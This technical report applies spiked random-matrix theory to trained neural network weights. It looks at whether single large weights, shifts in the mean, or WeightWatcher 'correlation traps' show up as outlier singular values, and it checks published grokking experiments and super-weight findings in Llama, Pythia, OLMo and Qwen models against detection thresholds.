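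A counting argument shows why very sparse spikes can be found below the spectral threshold, σ√n. There are about $\exp(n(H + \rho\log 2))$ candidate directions, where H = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). For each candidate x, the noise in $x^\top W x$ has variance 2σ², so the largest value over all candidates in pure noise is at most about 2σ√(n(H + ρ log 2)). The true direction gives θ. An exhaustive search therefore works below the threshold if 4(H + ρ log 2) is less than 1, which requires ρ below about 0.055. For n = 4,096, that is about 220 non-zero coordinates. The largest-entry test is fast, but it works below the threshold only for spikes with up to about 11 non-zero coordinates.

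### When the noise law is unknown

These direct tests assume that the noise is exactly normal with known σ. Heavy-tailed noise makes them less reliable, and it affects the entry test more than the singular-value test. If the noise follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the example matrix contains about 20,000 entries above the 6.35σ cutoff. The largest of them typically lengthens its row by 24 per cent, which triggers the row test too, while the false-alarm rate of the singular-value test rises only to about 6 per cent. If the tail exponent is below 4, the singular-value test also becomes unreliable.

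Errors in σ harm the singular-value test more than the largest-entry test. If an analyst underestimates σ by 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate of the largest-entry test rises from 1 to about 1.5 per cent, while the singular-value test gives a false alarm for nearly every noise matrix. The row test is also sensitive to errors in σ, but comparing each row with the median row removes this sensitivity.

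The sum test responds to a shift of only 0.0006σ in the average of all the entries, so any slight overall offset in a trained matrix will trigger it, even without a localized change. Butucea and Ingster show that their tests keep the same detection conditions when σ is estimated from the entries. Their result requires that no single entry account for a fixed share of the total shift, so it does not cover a single changed weight.

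Unequal variances affect both the entry test and the row test. A row whose noise has standard deviation 2σ typically contains an entry near 8σ, and neither the row test nor the spectrum can distinguish such a row from one with a fixed shift. The entry test is easier to repair, since each entry can be compared with the typical size of the others in its row and column. An entry of 8σ raises the variance estimate for its row by only 0.6 per cent, so it barely affects the comparison. This repair works if the noise scale is roughly a row factor times a column factor, but not if it varies in a more complicated way.

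If the noise is non-normal and its distribution is known, applying a suitable function to every entry before computing the eigenvalues can lower the spectral threshold for spread-out spikes. Perry and colleagues, who credit the idea to Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová, prove that under mild conditions the ordinary threshold can always be lowered this way. When the spike changes each entry only slightly, the most sensitive function is the negative derivative of the log noise density. For t-distributed noise with three degrees of freedom, it lowers the threshold for a spread-out spike in the example matrix from 82σ to 58σ. This function also shrinks very large entries almost to zero, which removes the false outliers that heavy-tailed noise produces but would also erase a single large weight.

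## Experiments that shuffle the weights of trained networks

A trained weight matrix often has many singular values above the bulk edge, and most of them come from learned patterns that span many rows and columns. An entrywise shuffle moves every entry to a random position, which destroys these patterns but keeps the entries' values. Any singular value above the edge after the shuffle must come from the entries' values, for example from one very large weight.

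WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing trained networks, applies this test. Its author, Charles Martin, and his colleagues call the surviving outliers correlation traps. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 link these traps to a late loss of accuracy in small networks.

### What the shuffle keeps

*SETOL* describes the method in three steps: shuffle the entries, compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and look for any beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge. In the covariance convention, an eigenvalue λ is a correlation trap if

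$$\lambda > \sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{n/m}\right)^2 + \Delta_{TW}.$$

The margin Δ_TW allows for the random variation of the edge. WeightWatcher estimates σ by fitting the Marchenko-Pastur law to the bulk of the shuffled matrix. A trap at λ corresponds to a singular value of √(mλ) in the units of W.

Shuffling makes each weight equally likely to land in any position. The matrix then behaves almost exactly like independent noise drawn from the trained weights, and rows that were noisier than others lose their extra variance. The table shows what happens to five changes of size 100σ in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix.

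| Change | Before the shuffle | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| One entry raised by 100σ | Outlier at 172σ | Outlier at 172σ |
| One row raised by 0.95σ | Outlier at 172σ | None |
| A 10 by 10 block raised by 10σ | Outlier at 172σ | None |
| Spread over the whole matrix, random signs | Outlier at 172σ | None |
| Every entry raised by 0.015σ | Outlier at 172σ | Outlier at 172σ |

Shuffling moves the single entry to a new row and column, but its size stays the same and the threshold does not depend on position. Shuffling also scatters the raised row over the matrix as 11,008 slightly raised entries. A heavy row therefore leaves a trap only if some of its entries are above 82σ, or close enough to it that they pass the threshold in combination.

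Shuffling the weights removes a learned spike with random signs, even a very strong one. A spike of 1,000σ changes a typical entry by only 0.15σ. Once shuffled, these changes act as extra noise, which raises the variance by 2.2 per cent and the edge by about 1.9σ.

### A non-zero mean also survives

The last row of the table is the main confound. If the weights have an average of $\bar w$, the matrix contains a constant part with $\bar w$ in every position. Rearranging a constant matrix changes nothing. This part is a spike of size

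$$\theta = |\bar w|\sqrt{nm},$$

so it produces an outlier once

$$|\bar w| > \frac{\sigma}{(nm)^{1/4}}.$$

In the example, the threshold for the mean is 0.012σ. A mean of 0.02σ would be invisible in a histogram of the weights, but it adds a spike of 134σ and produces a singular value of 189σ. As matrices grow, the single entry needed to produce a trap gets larger, while the mean needed gets smaller.

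A learned spike can also leave a nonzero mean after shuffling if the coordinates of u mostly share a sign and so do those of v. The size of the spike that remains is θ times the cosine between u and a constant vector, times the same cosine for v. If both cosines are 0.3, a learned spike of 1,000σ leaves 90σ, which is enough to produce a trap.

Subtracting the mean before the shuffle removes this confound and has almost no effect on a single large weight, because an entry of 100σ adds only about two millionths of σ to the mean of 45 million weights. A constant matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so a non-zero mean can produce at most one trap per matrix, and any additional traps must come from large entries.

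None of the published procedures includes this subtraction. *SETOL* describes a trap as the sign of an anomalously large mean and suggests that recentring may help when training has shifted the mean harmlessly, but its three-step procedure leaves recentring out. So does the five-step version in Prakash and Martin (2026), *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, call the matrix whose eigenvalues they study "un-centred". The WeightWatcher code may still subtract the mean automatically.

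### Traps in networks trained for a very long time

*SETOL* reports an early example in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With a learning rate 16 times the normal value, the eigenvalues of the shuffled first layer followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. At 32 times, one eigenvalue (the trap) separated from the bulk, and accuracy fell on both the training and test data. The higher learning rate could have caused both effects, so this does not show that the trap reduced accuracy.

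The later experiments study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly improves. Prakash and Martin continued training long after that improvement and found that test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this third phase anti-grokking.

In their 2025 experiment, they trained a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, for 10 million steps. The initial weights were eight times the usual size, and the main runs had no weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero). Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent. By the end, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6 between runs, and the second layer had one.

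Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, also studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its training accuracy was 100 per cent in all three phases, but its test accuracy averaged 40 per cent in the first, 97 in the second and 68 in the third. None of its eight weight matrices had traps in the first two phases, and each had between three and seven in the third. Chance is below 1 per cent for this task and 10 per cent for MNIST, so both networks kept much of what they had learned, although the abstract describes test accuracy as collapsing "back to chance".

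In the May 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on artificial facts about 2,000 entities for 1.5 million steps, with slight weight decay. The model had to combine two facts to answer a question, such as one linking A to B and another linking B to C. Traps were rare while test accuracy improved, and became more common around when the test loss reached its minimum and accuracy began to fall.

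It is less clear exactly when the traps appear. A table in the 2025 paper lists one trap in each of the first two MNIST layers at peak test accuracy, although the accompanying text says that none appeared before the collapse. Another table in the same paper, and the tables in both 2026 papers, list zero at the peak. The timing matters because a trap could warn of the decline in accuracy only if it appeared by the peak, before the decline began.

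### Which weights the traps imply

The largest trap that Prakash and Martin plot has an eigenvalue of about 10^6.5. It appears in the shuffled second layer of the MNIST network just before the collapse, where the fitted σ is about 0.99. If the plotted eigenvalue is accurate, the singular value is √(200 × 3.2 million), or about 25,000σ, in a 200 by 200 matrix. That would require either a single entry of about 25,000σ or a mean entry of about 126σ.

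Neither fits the reported weights. After the collapse, the largest weight in the second layer was −4.68. PyTorch's default initialization, scaled by eight, gives this layer a starting standard deviation of 0.327. Even if all 40,000 weights had magnitude 4.68, rescaling σ to 1 would give an eigenvalue of only about 41,000, or 10^4.6. The figure could come from a run with larger weights, but a single entry of 25,000σ is implausible in any run with these settings. Such an entry would be about 8,200 in the original units. The AdamW optimizer rarely moves a weight by more than about the learning rate in one step, so at a rate of 0.0005, a weight could move only about 500 in a million steps. The plot probably uses a different scale.

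The reported weights are more useful. In the next table, σ is the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights, on the assumption that most of the weights kept roughly the same spread during training.

| Layer | Most extreme weights after the collapse | In units of σ | Spectral threshold | Bulk edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 200 by 784 | −14.78 and 5.67 | 90σ and 34σ | 19.9σ | 42.1σ |
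| Second, 200 by 200 | −4.68 and 1.11 | 14.3σ and 3.4σ | 14.1σ | 28.3σ |
| Third, 10 by 200 | −1.61 and 2.56 | 4.9σ and 7.8σ | 6.7σ | 17.3σ |

In the first layer, each of the two weights is large enough to produce a trap by itself. By the location formula, their singular values are about 95σ and 48σ. In the covariance convention with σ = 1, the corresponding eigenvalues are 11.5 and 2.9, both above the edge of 2.3. Large entries must also account for most of the other traps in this layer, since a mean can produce only one.

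Prakash and Martin prove that a single weight produces a trap if it is larger than the bulk edge, but they wrongly equate the edge with the threshold of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, which is about half as large. The weight of 34σ is below the edge at 42σ, so it doesn't meet their condition, but it is well above the actual threshold.

The second layer is harder to explain. Its largest weight is almost exactly at the threshold, but reliable detection in a matrix of this size takes an entry near 20σ. Its single trap could come from a mean of about 0.1σ, from several large weights together, or from a bulk that narrowed during training. None of the three papers tabulates the mean of a layer's weights, so the cause can't be determined from them.

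Their descriptions of the traps also differ. The conclusions of the 2025 and February 2026 papers describe them as one or more spikes in the weight matrix, which cause a large shift in the mean of its entries. By May 2026, Prakash and Martin attribute them more often to several large or moderately large entries than to one extreme weight. After a shuffle, such entries reinforce one another only if they land in the same row or column. In a 200 by 784 matrix, 20 large entries would on average include about one pair that shares a row or column. Two entries of 14σ in one row have the same effect as a single entry of 20σ.

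Repeating the shuffle can distinguish these cases. A mean or a single entry well above the threshold produces a trap in every shuffle, while a trap that depends on two entries landing in the same row appears in only some. Prakash and Martin report that the number of traps changes slightly between shuffles but stays clearly above zero after the collapse. This suggests that most of the traps do not depend on which entries happen to share a row.

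The bulk also changed. In the first MNIST layer, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the shuffled eigenvalues and the fitted law rose from 0.02 at peak accuracy to 0.30 after the collapse. Nine traps among 200 eigenvalues account for at most 0.045 of that gap, so the remaining eigenvalues also fit the law poorly, as they would if the entries had become heavy-tailed. The poor fit makes the fitted edge and the trap count less reliable.

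### Replacing the traps

To test whether traps affect a network's behaviour, Prakash and Martin replaced them one at a time with random vectors. They ran the original and modified networks on random inputs and compared the outputs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Within each network, the divergence closely followed the change in test accuracy after the replacement. Calculating it requires no training or test data, so it could help users decide which traps to investigate.

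But replacing a trap seldom repaired the network. In most cases, either test accuracy fell further and training accuracy also fell, or the effect was very small and sometimes positive. Prakash and Martin classify a trap as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so a trap that the network relies on also counts as harmful. The test shows that some traps matter to the network, but it doesn't show that they caused the loss of accuracy.

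The clearest sign of a harmful effect comes from the MNIST network. After the collapse, when given random noise with the same mean and variance as the images, it almost always predicted the digit 5. Replacing a trap direction in the first layer substantially reduced its bias towards 5 on real test images. When training continued after a localized trap was removed, the trap typically came back.

The top right singular vector of the unshuffled first layer, drawn as an image, also changed from noise to a smooth ring at peak accuracy and then to a shape resembling an 8. Prakash and Martin interpret this as memorization of a training example. But the digit shape cannot be the trap, because it is spread over many pixels and the shuffle would destroy it. By comparison, the weight of −14.78 would give a singular vector with about 91 per cent of its squared length on a single pixel. The May paper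 accepts this distinction and treats the trap as a sign of overfitting, separate from the learned pattern.

### Whether traps cause or predict the collapse

Prakash and Martin's best argument is that traps appear in the third phase but not the first, although both phases have high training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Poor test accuracy alone therefore does not explain the traps. They also compared traps with three other measures of training progress, including the share of inactive units, and found that none of those three clearly identified the collapse. The phases occurred in the same order across random seeds, although the collapse began at different steps.

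They also offer a mechanism. Suppose some output of the network depends on many directions in a layer, with sensitivity b and variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $v_k$. Its total variance is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(b\cdot v_k)^2.$$

One very large $\lambda_k$ can dominate this sum, so that the output depends on a single direction instead of averaging over many. This happens only if b has a substantial component along that direction. The size of a trap does not show whether b has such a component, so the replacement test is needed.

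With a weight decay of 0.01, the MNIST network ended with fewer traps (two in the first layer and one in the second), and its test accuracy fell only slightly before levelling off near its peak. This supports a link between traps and the decline in test accuracy, but weight decay restrains all large weights, so it could have affected accuracy by some other route. The network also kept most of its accuracy despite its remaining traps, so a trap does not by itself imply a collapse in accuracy.

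Prakash and Martin also tested whether traps merely reflect the overall size of the weights by changing the initial scale of the MNIST network. They again found traps only in the third phase. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its trap count, because σ and every singular value grow by the same factor. But the norm of all the weights averaged 17.5, 16.8 and 27.6 in the three phases, so in this run it also distinguished the collapse from the earlier phases. The output layer in this run averaged 5.5 traps, but a 10 by 200 matrix has only ten singular values, so few remain inside the edge to form a bulk for comparison.

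In these small networks, traps accompany the late loss of accuracy. Showing that they cause or predict this loss would require networks that develop traps at different times for reasons unrelated to the length of training, or a way to prevent large weights without otherwise changing the training. Prakash and Martin warn against using trap counts as general scores of model quality or safety, and they do not claim that all overfitting produces traps.

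They also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They suggest that these models may have overfitted their training data, but describe the counts as screening evidence that does not establish harmful behaviour. A nonzero mean weight is a greater concern here than in the small networks, because a smaller mean can produce a trap in a larger matrix. A first-layer MNIST matrix needs a mean of 0.05σ, while a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 needs only a quarter of that. A single trap in such a matrix is therefore weak evidence of a very large weight unless a trap still appears after subtracting the mean and shuffling again.

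## The largest weights of released language models measured against the threshold

Some released language models contain individual weights large enough to produce an outlier singular value by themselves. In the small model Pythia-70m, one weight is about 37 to 57 times the noise scale σ, and the threshold is 23σ or 32σ, depending on which matrix contains it. It is usually still unknown whether super weights, the single weights whose removal badly damages a model, exceed the threshold, because the main published list gives their positions but not their sizes.

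The conversions to σ and the verdicts below are this report's own calculations from published figures. Where a paper does not give σ for the matrix concerned, the calculation uses a range of values.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found the first super weights. The one in Llama-7B is at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of an early down-projection, the last matrix in a feed-forward layer. This matrix is 4,096 by 11,008, the same shape as the running example. Setting the weight to zero cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70 to 35 per cent and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero lowered accuracy by only about one point, even though some of them were larger than the super weight.

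Yu and colleagues find super weights through activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They run one prompt and look for a down-projection with one huge input and one huge output. If input k and the weight in row j and column k are both large, their product dominates output j, so the positions of the huge output and input give the weight's row and column.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights at the published positions in five models and confirmed the effect. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, although accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73 to 61 per cent. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so size alone is a poor guide to importance. The second group could still have super weights, since a search by size can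 miss them.

Large activations also don't prove that a model depends on a weight. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) tested several mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their subnetworks. All had candidate super weights, but setting these to zero stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text.

### One weight in Pythia-70m

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) has the best data for a direct comparison. (This is not the Ding who proved the theorem for fixed spikes.) The paper fits a Weibull distribution, which has one shape and one scale parameter, to the middle 80 per cent of the weight sizes. In Pythia-70m, the largest weight was about 1.0 after 5,000 training steps and 1.2 when training ended at 143,000 steps. The final value was 14.3 times the 99th percentile of the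 weight sizes.

Ding pooled 14,155,776 weights, exactly the number in six layers that each have one 512 by 512 attention-output matrix and two 512 by 2,048 feed-forward matrices. If the sample has these shapes, the threshold is 22.6σ for the square matrices and 32σ for the feed-forward matrices.

Ding's figures also allow several estimates of σ. For normal weights, the fitted Weibull scale is 0.8875σ and the 99th percentile of the absolute values is 2.576σ. The pooled weights have a Weibull scale of 0.0232, so σ is 0.0232/0.8875 = 0.0261 and the weight of 1.2 is 46σ. The other estimates work the same way.

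| Basis for σ | σ | Size of the weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile, all pooled weights | 0.0326 | 37σ | 22.6σ or 32σ |
| Weibull scale, all pooled weights | 0.0261 | 46σ | 22.6σ or 32σ |
| Weibull scale, feed-forward matrices | 0.0274 | 44σ | 32σ |
| Weibull scale, attention-output matrices | 0.0210 | 57σ | 22.6σ |

The weight is above the threshold in every case. The lowest estimate, 37σ, is slightly below the 39σ needed for reliable detection in a feed-forward matrix. It is also the least trustworthy, because pooling matrices with different noise scales raises the 99th percentile.

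For a weight of 44σ in a feed-forward matrix, the location formula gives a singular value of 71σ, just above the edge at 68σ. The left singular vector would have 56 per cent of its squared length at the weight's row, and the right singular vector would have 35 per cent at its column. In an attention-output matrix, the same weight would give a singular value of 66σ, far above the edge at 45σ.

The weight may have crossed the threshold during training. At step 5,000 it was 9.8 times the 99th percentile, or roughly 25σ to 32σ. Between then and the end of training, the weight grew by 20 per cent and the 99th percentile fell by 18 per cent, both of which made the weight more visible.

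### The largest weights in eight models

Ding also gives the ratio of the largest weight to the 99th percentile for each block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer) of eight models. If the weights are normally distributed, multiplying this ratio by 2.6 gives the largest weight in units of σ. For the pooled Pythia-70m weights, with σ taken from the Weibull scale, the factor is 3.2. The table shows the range given by the two factors beside the threshold for each model's feed-forward matrices.

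| Model | Feed-forward matrix | Threshold | Largest weight, typical block | Largest weight, most extreme block | Outlier in the most extreme block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 by 2,048 | 32σ | 19–23σ | 40–50σ | Yes |
| Pythia-160m | 768 by 3,072 | 39σ | 17–21σ | 35–43σ | Uncertain |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 by 4,096 | 45σ | 21–26σ | 50–63σ | Yes |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 by 8,192 | 64σ | 29–36σ | 55–69σ | Uncertain |
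| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 by 16,384 | 91σ | 22–28σ | 81–100σ | Uncertain |
| OLMo-1-7B | 4,096 by 11,008 | 82σ | 71–89σ | 276–343σ | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 by 13,824 | 92σ | 45–55σ | 61–76σ | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 by 12,288 | 84σ | 45–55σ | 104–129σ | Yes |

In seven of the eight models, the largest weight in a typical block is below the threshold. In OLMo-1-7B, it is too close to the threshold to call. All these weights are far larger than normal noise would produce, so the largest-entry test would detect all of them. OLMo's most extreme weight is the clearest outlier. Even at 276σ, it would produce a singular value near 303σ, well above the edge at 169σ.

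These comparisons are approximate because the matrix that contains the weight may be noisier or quieter than its block as a whole. Attention matrices also have lower thresholds because they are smaller. In Pythia-160m, for example, a weight of 35σ would produce an outlier in the attention-output matrix, where the threshold is 28σ, but not in a feed-forward matrix.

Ding calls these isolated weights super-weights, but measures their sizes without testing what happens when they are removed. The negative results of Subramanian and colleagues make it unsafe to assume that these weights matter to the model.

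### Super weights in quiet columns

*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for finding super weights from the weights alone. The rule selects columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median size in the column. It recovers the published super weight positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

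The rule's factor of 1,000 compares a weight with the median size of the entries in its own column. For normal noise, that median is 0.67 times the noise scale, so the weight is at least 670 times the column's noise scale. The threshold, however, depends mainly on the noise in the rest of the matrix. In Llama-2-7B it is 82σ for an ordinary column and 104σ for a silent one, where σ is the matrix's noise scale. A weight that only just meets the rule therefore produces an outlier if its column's noise scale is at least 15 per cent of the matrix's. The figure is 17 per cent for Llama-2-13B and 16 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

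The other weights in a super weight's column are probably small, since Ren and colleagues describe the weights next to a super weight as near zero. They study compression, which spreads a small part of the large weight onto these neighbours. A huge activation then multiplies the resulting errors. In one 4-bit compression of Llama-2-7B, a single column accounted for 0.020 of the total excess loss of 0.067.

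The average Weibull scale that Ding reports for the attention-output and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B implies a σ of about 0.011. In an ordinary column, a weight 1,000 times the median magnitude would therefore be about 7.4. Qin (*The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, 2024) found weights up to 93 in Llama-3-70B and reports that these exceed the largest weights in every layer of Llama-3-8B by orders of magnitude. This suggests that no weight in Llama-3-8B is much above 1.

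A weight of 1 would be about 92σ. To meet the rule, its column would need a median of at most 0.001, which means a noise scale of about 14 per cent of the average. The threshold in such a column is about 108σ, so the super weight probably does not produce an outlier by itself. However, an error of 15 per cent in σ could reverse this conclusion, and σ in the down-projection that contains the weight may well differ from the model's average by that much.

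For Mistral-7B, Ding's figures imply a σ of about 0.0029. The super weight at row 2,070 and column 7,310 would need to exceed about 0.26 in an ordinary column, or 0.32 in a silent one, to show up in the singular values. For OLMo-7B the thresholds are about 0.30 and 0.37. Anyone with a copy of these models can check whether the weights exceed these thresholds by looking up each weight and computing the standard deviation of its matrix.

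### Super weights that share a row or column

In several models, two or three super weights lie in the same row or column of one matrix. Together they form a single spike whose squared size is the sum of their squares, so the spike can show up in the singular values even if each weight is below the threshold for one weight. The table applies this to the positions that Yu and colleagues list, assuming ordinary noise and super weights of equal size. Layers are numbered from zero.

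| Model and layer | Super weights in the matrix | Matrix | Threshold for one weight | Size each one needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, layer 2 | One | 4,096 by 11,008 | 82σ | 82σ |
| Llama-13B, layer 2 | Two in row 2,231 | 5,120 by 13,824 | 92σ | 65σ |
| Llama-30B, layer 3 | Two in row 5,633 | 6,656 by 17,920 | 105σ | 74σ |
| OLMo-1B, layer 1 | Two in row 1,764 | 2,048 by 8,192 | 64σ | 45σ |
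| Phi-3-mini, layer 2 | Three in column 808 | 3,072 by 8,192 | 71σ | 41σ |

The published lists may also leave out large weights that belong to the same spike. For Llama-2-7B, Yu and colleagues list only one super weight, in row 2,533. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that large weights in the same down-projection amplify outputs 1,415 and 2,533. If both weights multiply the same huge input, they lie in the same column and contribute to the same spike.

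### Large columns and crowded tails

The largest weights in Llama-3-70B are well above the threshold, but their effects combine with those of other weights. Qin found values up to 93 in the first value matrix, which produces the content that attention passes on. This matrix is 1,024 by 8,192, so its threshold is 54σ, and a weight of 93 would fall below it only if σ were more than 1.7. In the corresponding matrices of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B, the largest weight is below 0.1.

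When the weights of Llama-3-70B are plotted as heights, the large ones form what Qin calls "walls", each at a single input position. A wall is a column with many large entries, so the largest single weight understates the size of the spike.

Such columns also make σ hard to estimate. *KronQ* (2026) reports a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 9.21 across the columns of Llama-3-70B's first query matrix. If this refers to column lengths, the average squared length is 86 times the square of the average length. A few columns would then hold about 99 per cent of the total squared weight, and the standard deviation of all the entries would be at least nine times the noise scale of an ordinary column. The median singular value would give a much better estimate of σ.

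The same measure is 0.37 for Llama-2-70B. In a square matrix, a column produces an outlier once it is 41 per cent longer than the rest. With this much variation among 8,192 columns, many probably exceed that length. If so, there are too many to treat as separate spikes, and the bulk edge has to be calculated from the full variance profile.

Pythia-70m shows a similar problem in its individual weights. Besides the largest weights, Ding reports each block's excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights divided by the square of their average second power, minus 3. It is zero for normally distributed weights. A single weight of xσ adds about x⁴/N in a block of N weights. The three matrices in Ding's pooled sample together have 2.36 million weights per block, so one weight of 50σ adds about 2.6. The most extreme block has an excess kurtosis of 197, which would take at least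 70 weights of that size.

This does not fit Ding's description of one or a handful of weights separating from the rest. Seventy weights of 50σ in one column would form a spike of about 420σ. If they were scattered over the block, they would produce many separate outlier singular values, as heavy-tailed noise does. The kurtosis would be the same in both cases, but a list of the positions of the largest weights would distinguish them.

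### What the singular vectors should look like

An outlier's singular vectors can identify its source. A single large weight produces one large coordinate in both the left and right vectors, while a wall produces one only in the right vector.

The relevant outlier singular value may not be the largest, since learned directions can produce larger ones. To check whether the super weight in Llama-7B contributes to the outliers, one can compute the singular vectors for every outlier in the down-projection and add up their squared coordinates at row 3,968 and at column 7,003. Large sums at both positions would suggest that it does. Setting the weight to zero and recomputing the singular values would show how much it contributes.

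In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang et al. (2025) studied tokens (words or pieces of words) with exceptionally large activations. They approximated parts of a model by matrices and found that the leading right singular vector triggers these activations. But such a matrix stands for several operations in sequence, and the down-projection alone may have a different leading singular vector, so the result does not show that a super weight stands out in its own matrix.

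### Why importance and visibility differ

A super weight matters because of the activation it multiplies. An and colleagues found activations up to about a thousand times the average in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. Suppose a down-projection of the same shape has a weight of 20σ that multiplies an input 1,000 times the typical size. In units of σ times a typical input, the weight contributes 20,000 to its output. The other 11,007 inputs together contribute about 105, since their signs are mixed. The weight determines almost all of that output, although it is only a quarter of the size needed to produce an outlying singular value.

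This example also suggests why the other weights in a super weight's column are near zero. The huge input multiplies every weight in that column. If the others were as large as ordinary noise, the input would contribute about 1,000 to each of the other 4,095 outputs, ten times as much as all the remaining inputs together. Keeping them near zero confines the effect to the intended output, but it also raises the spectral threshold, which makes the super weight harder to see in the singular values.

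When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, the large activation shrank by 75 per cent. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

Rescaling can change a matrix's singular values without changing what the model computes. Qin multiplies a column of a weight matrix by a constant and divides the corresponding input by the same constant. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, well-chosen constants reduced weights above 60 in the first query matrix to below 2.

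The same method works for a super weight in a Llama down-projection. Each input to this matrix scales in proportion to one row of the up-projection, an earlier matrix in the same layer. If we divide that row by 10 and multiply the matching column of the down-projection by 10, the changes cancel exactly and the model's outputs stay the same. A super weight of 20σ in that column becomes 200σ and produces an outlier among the singular values.
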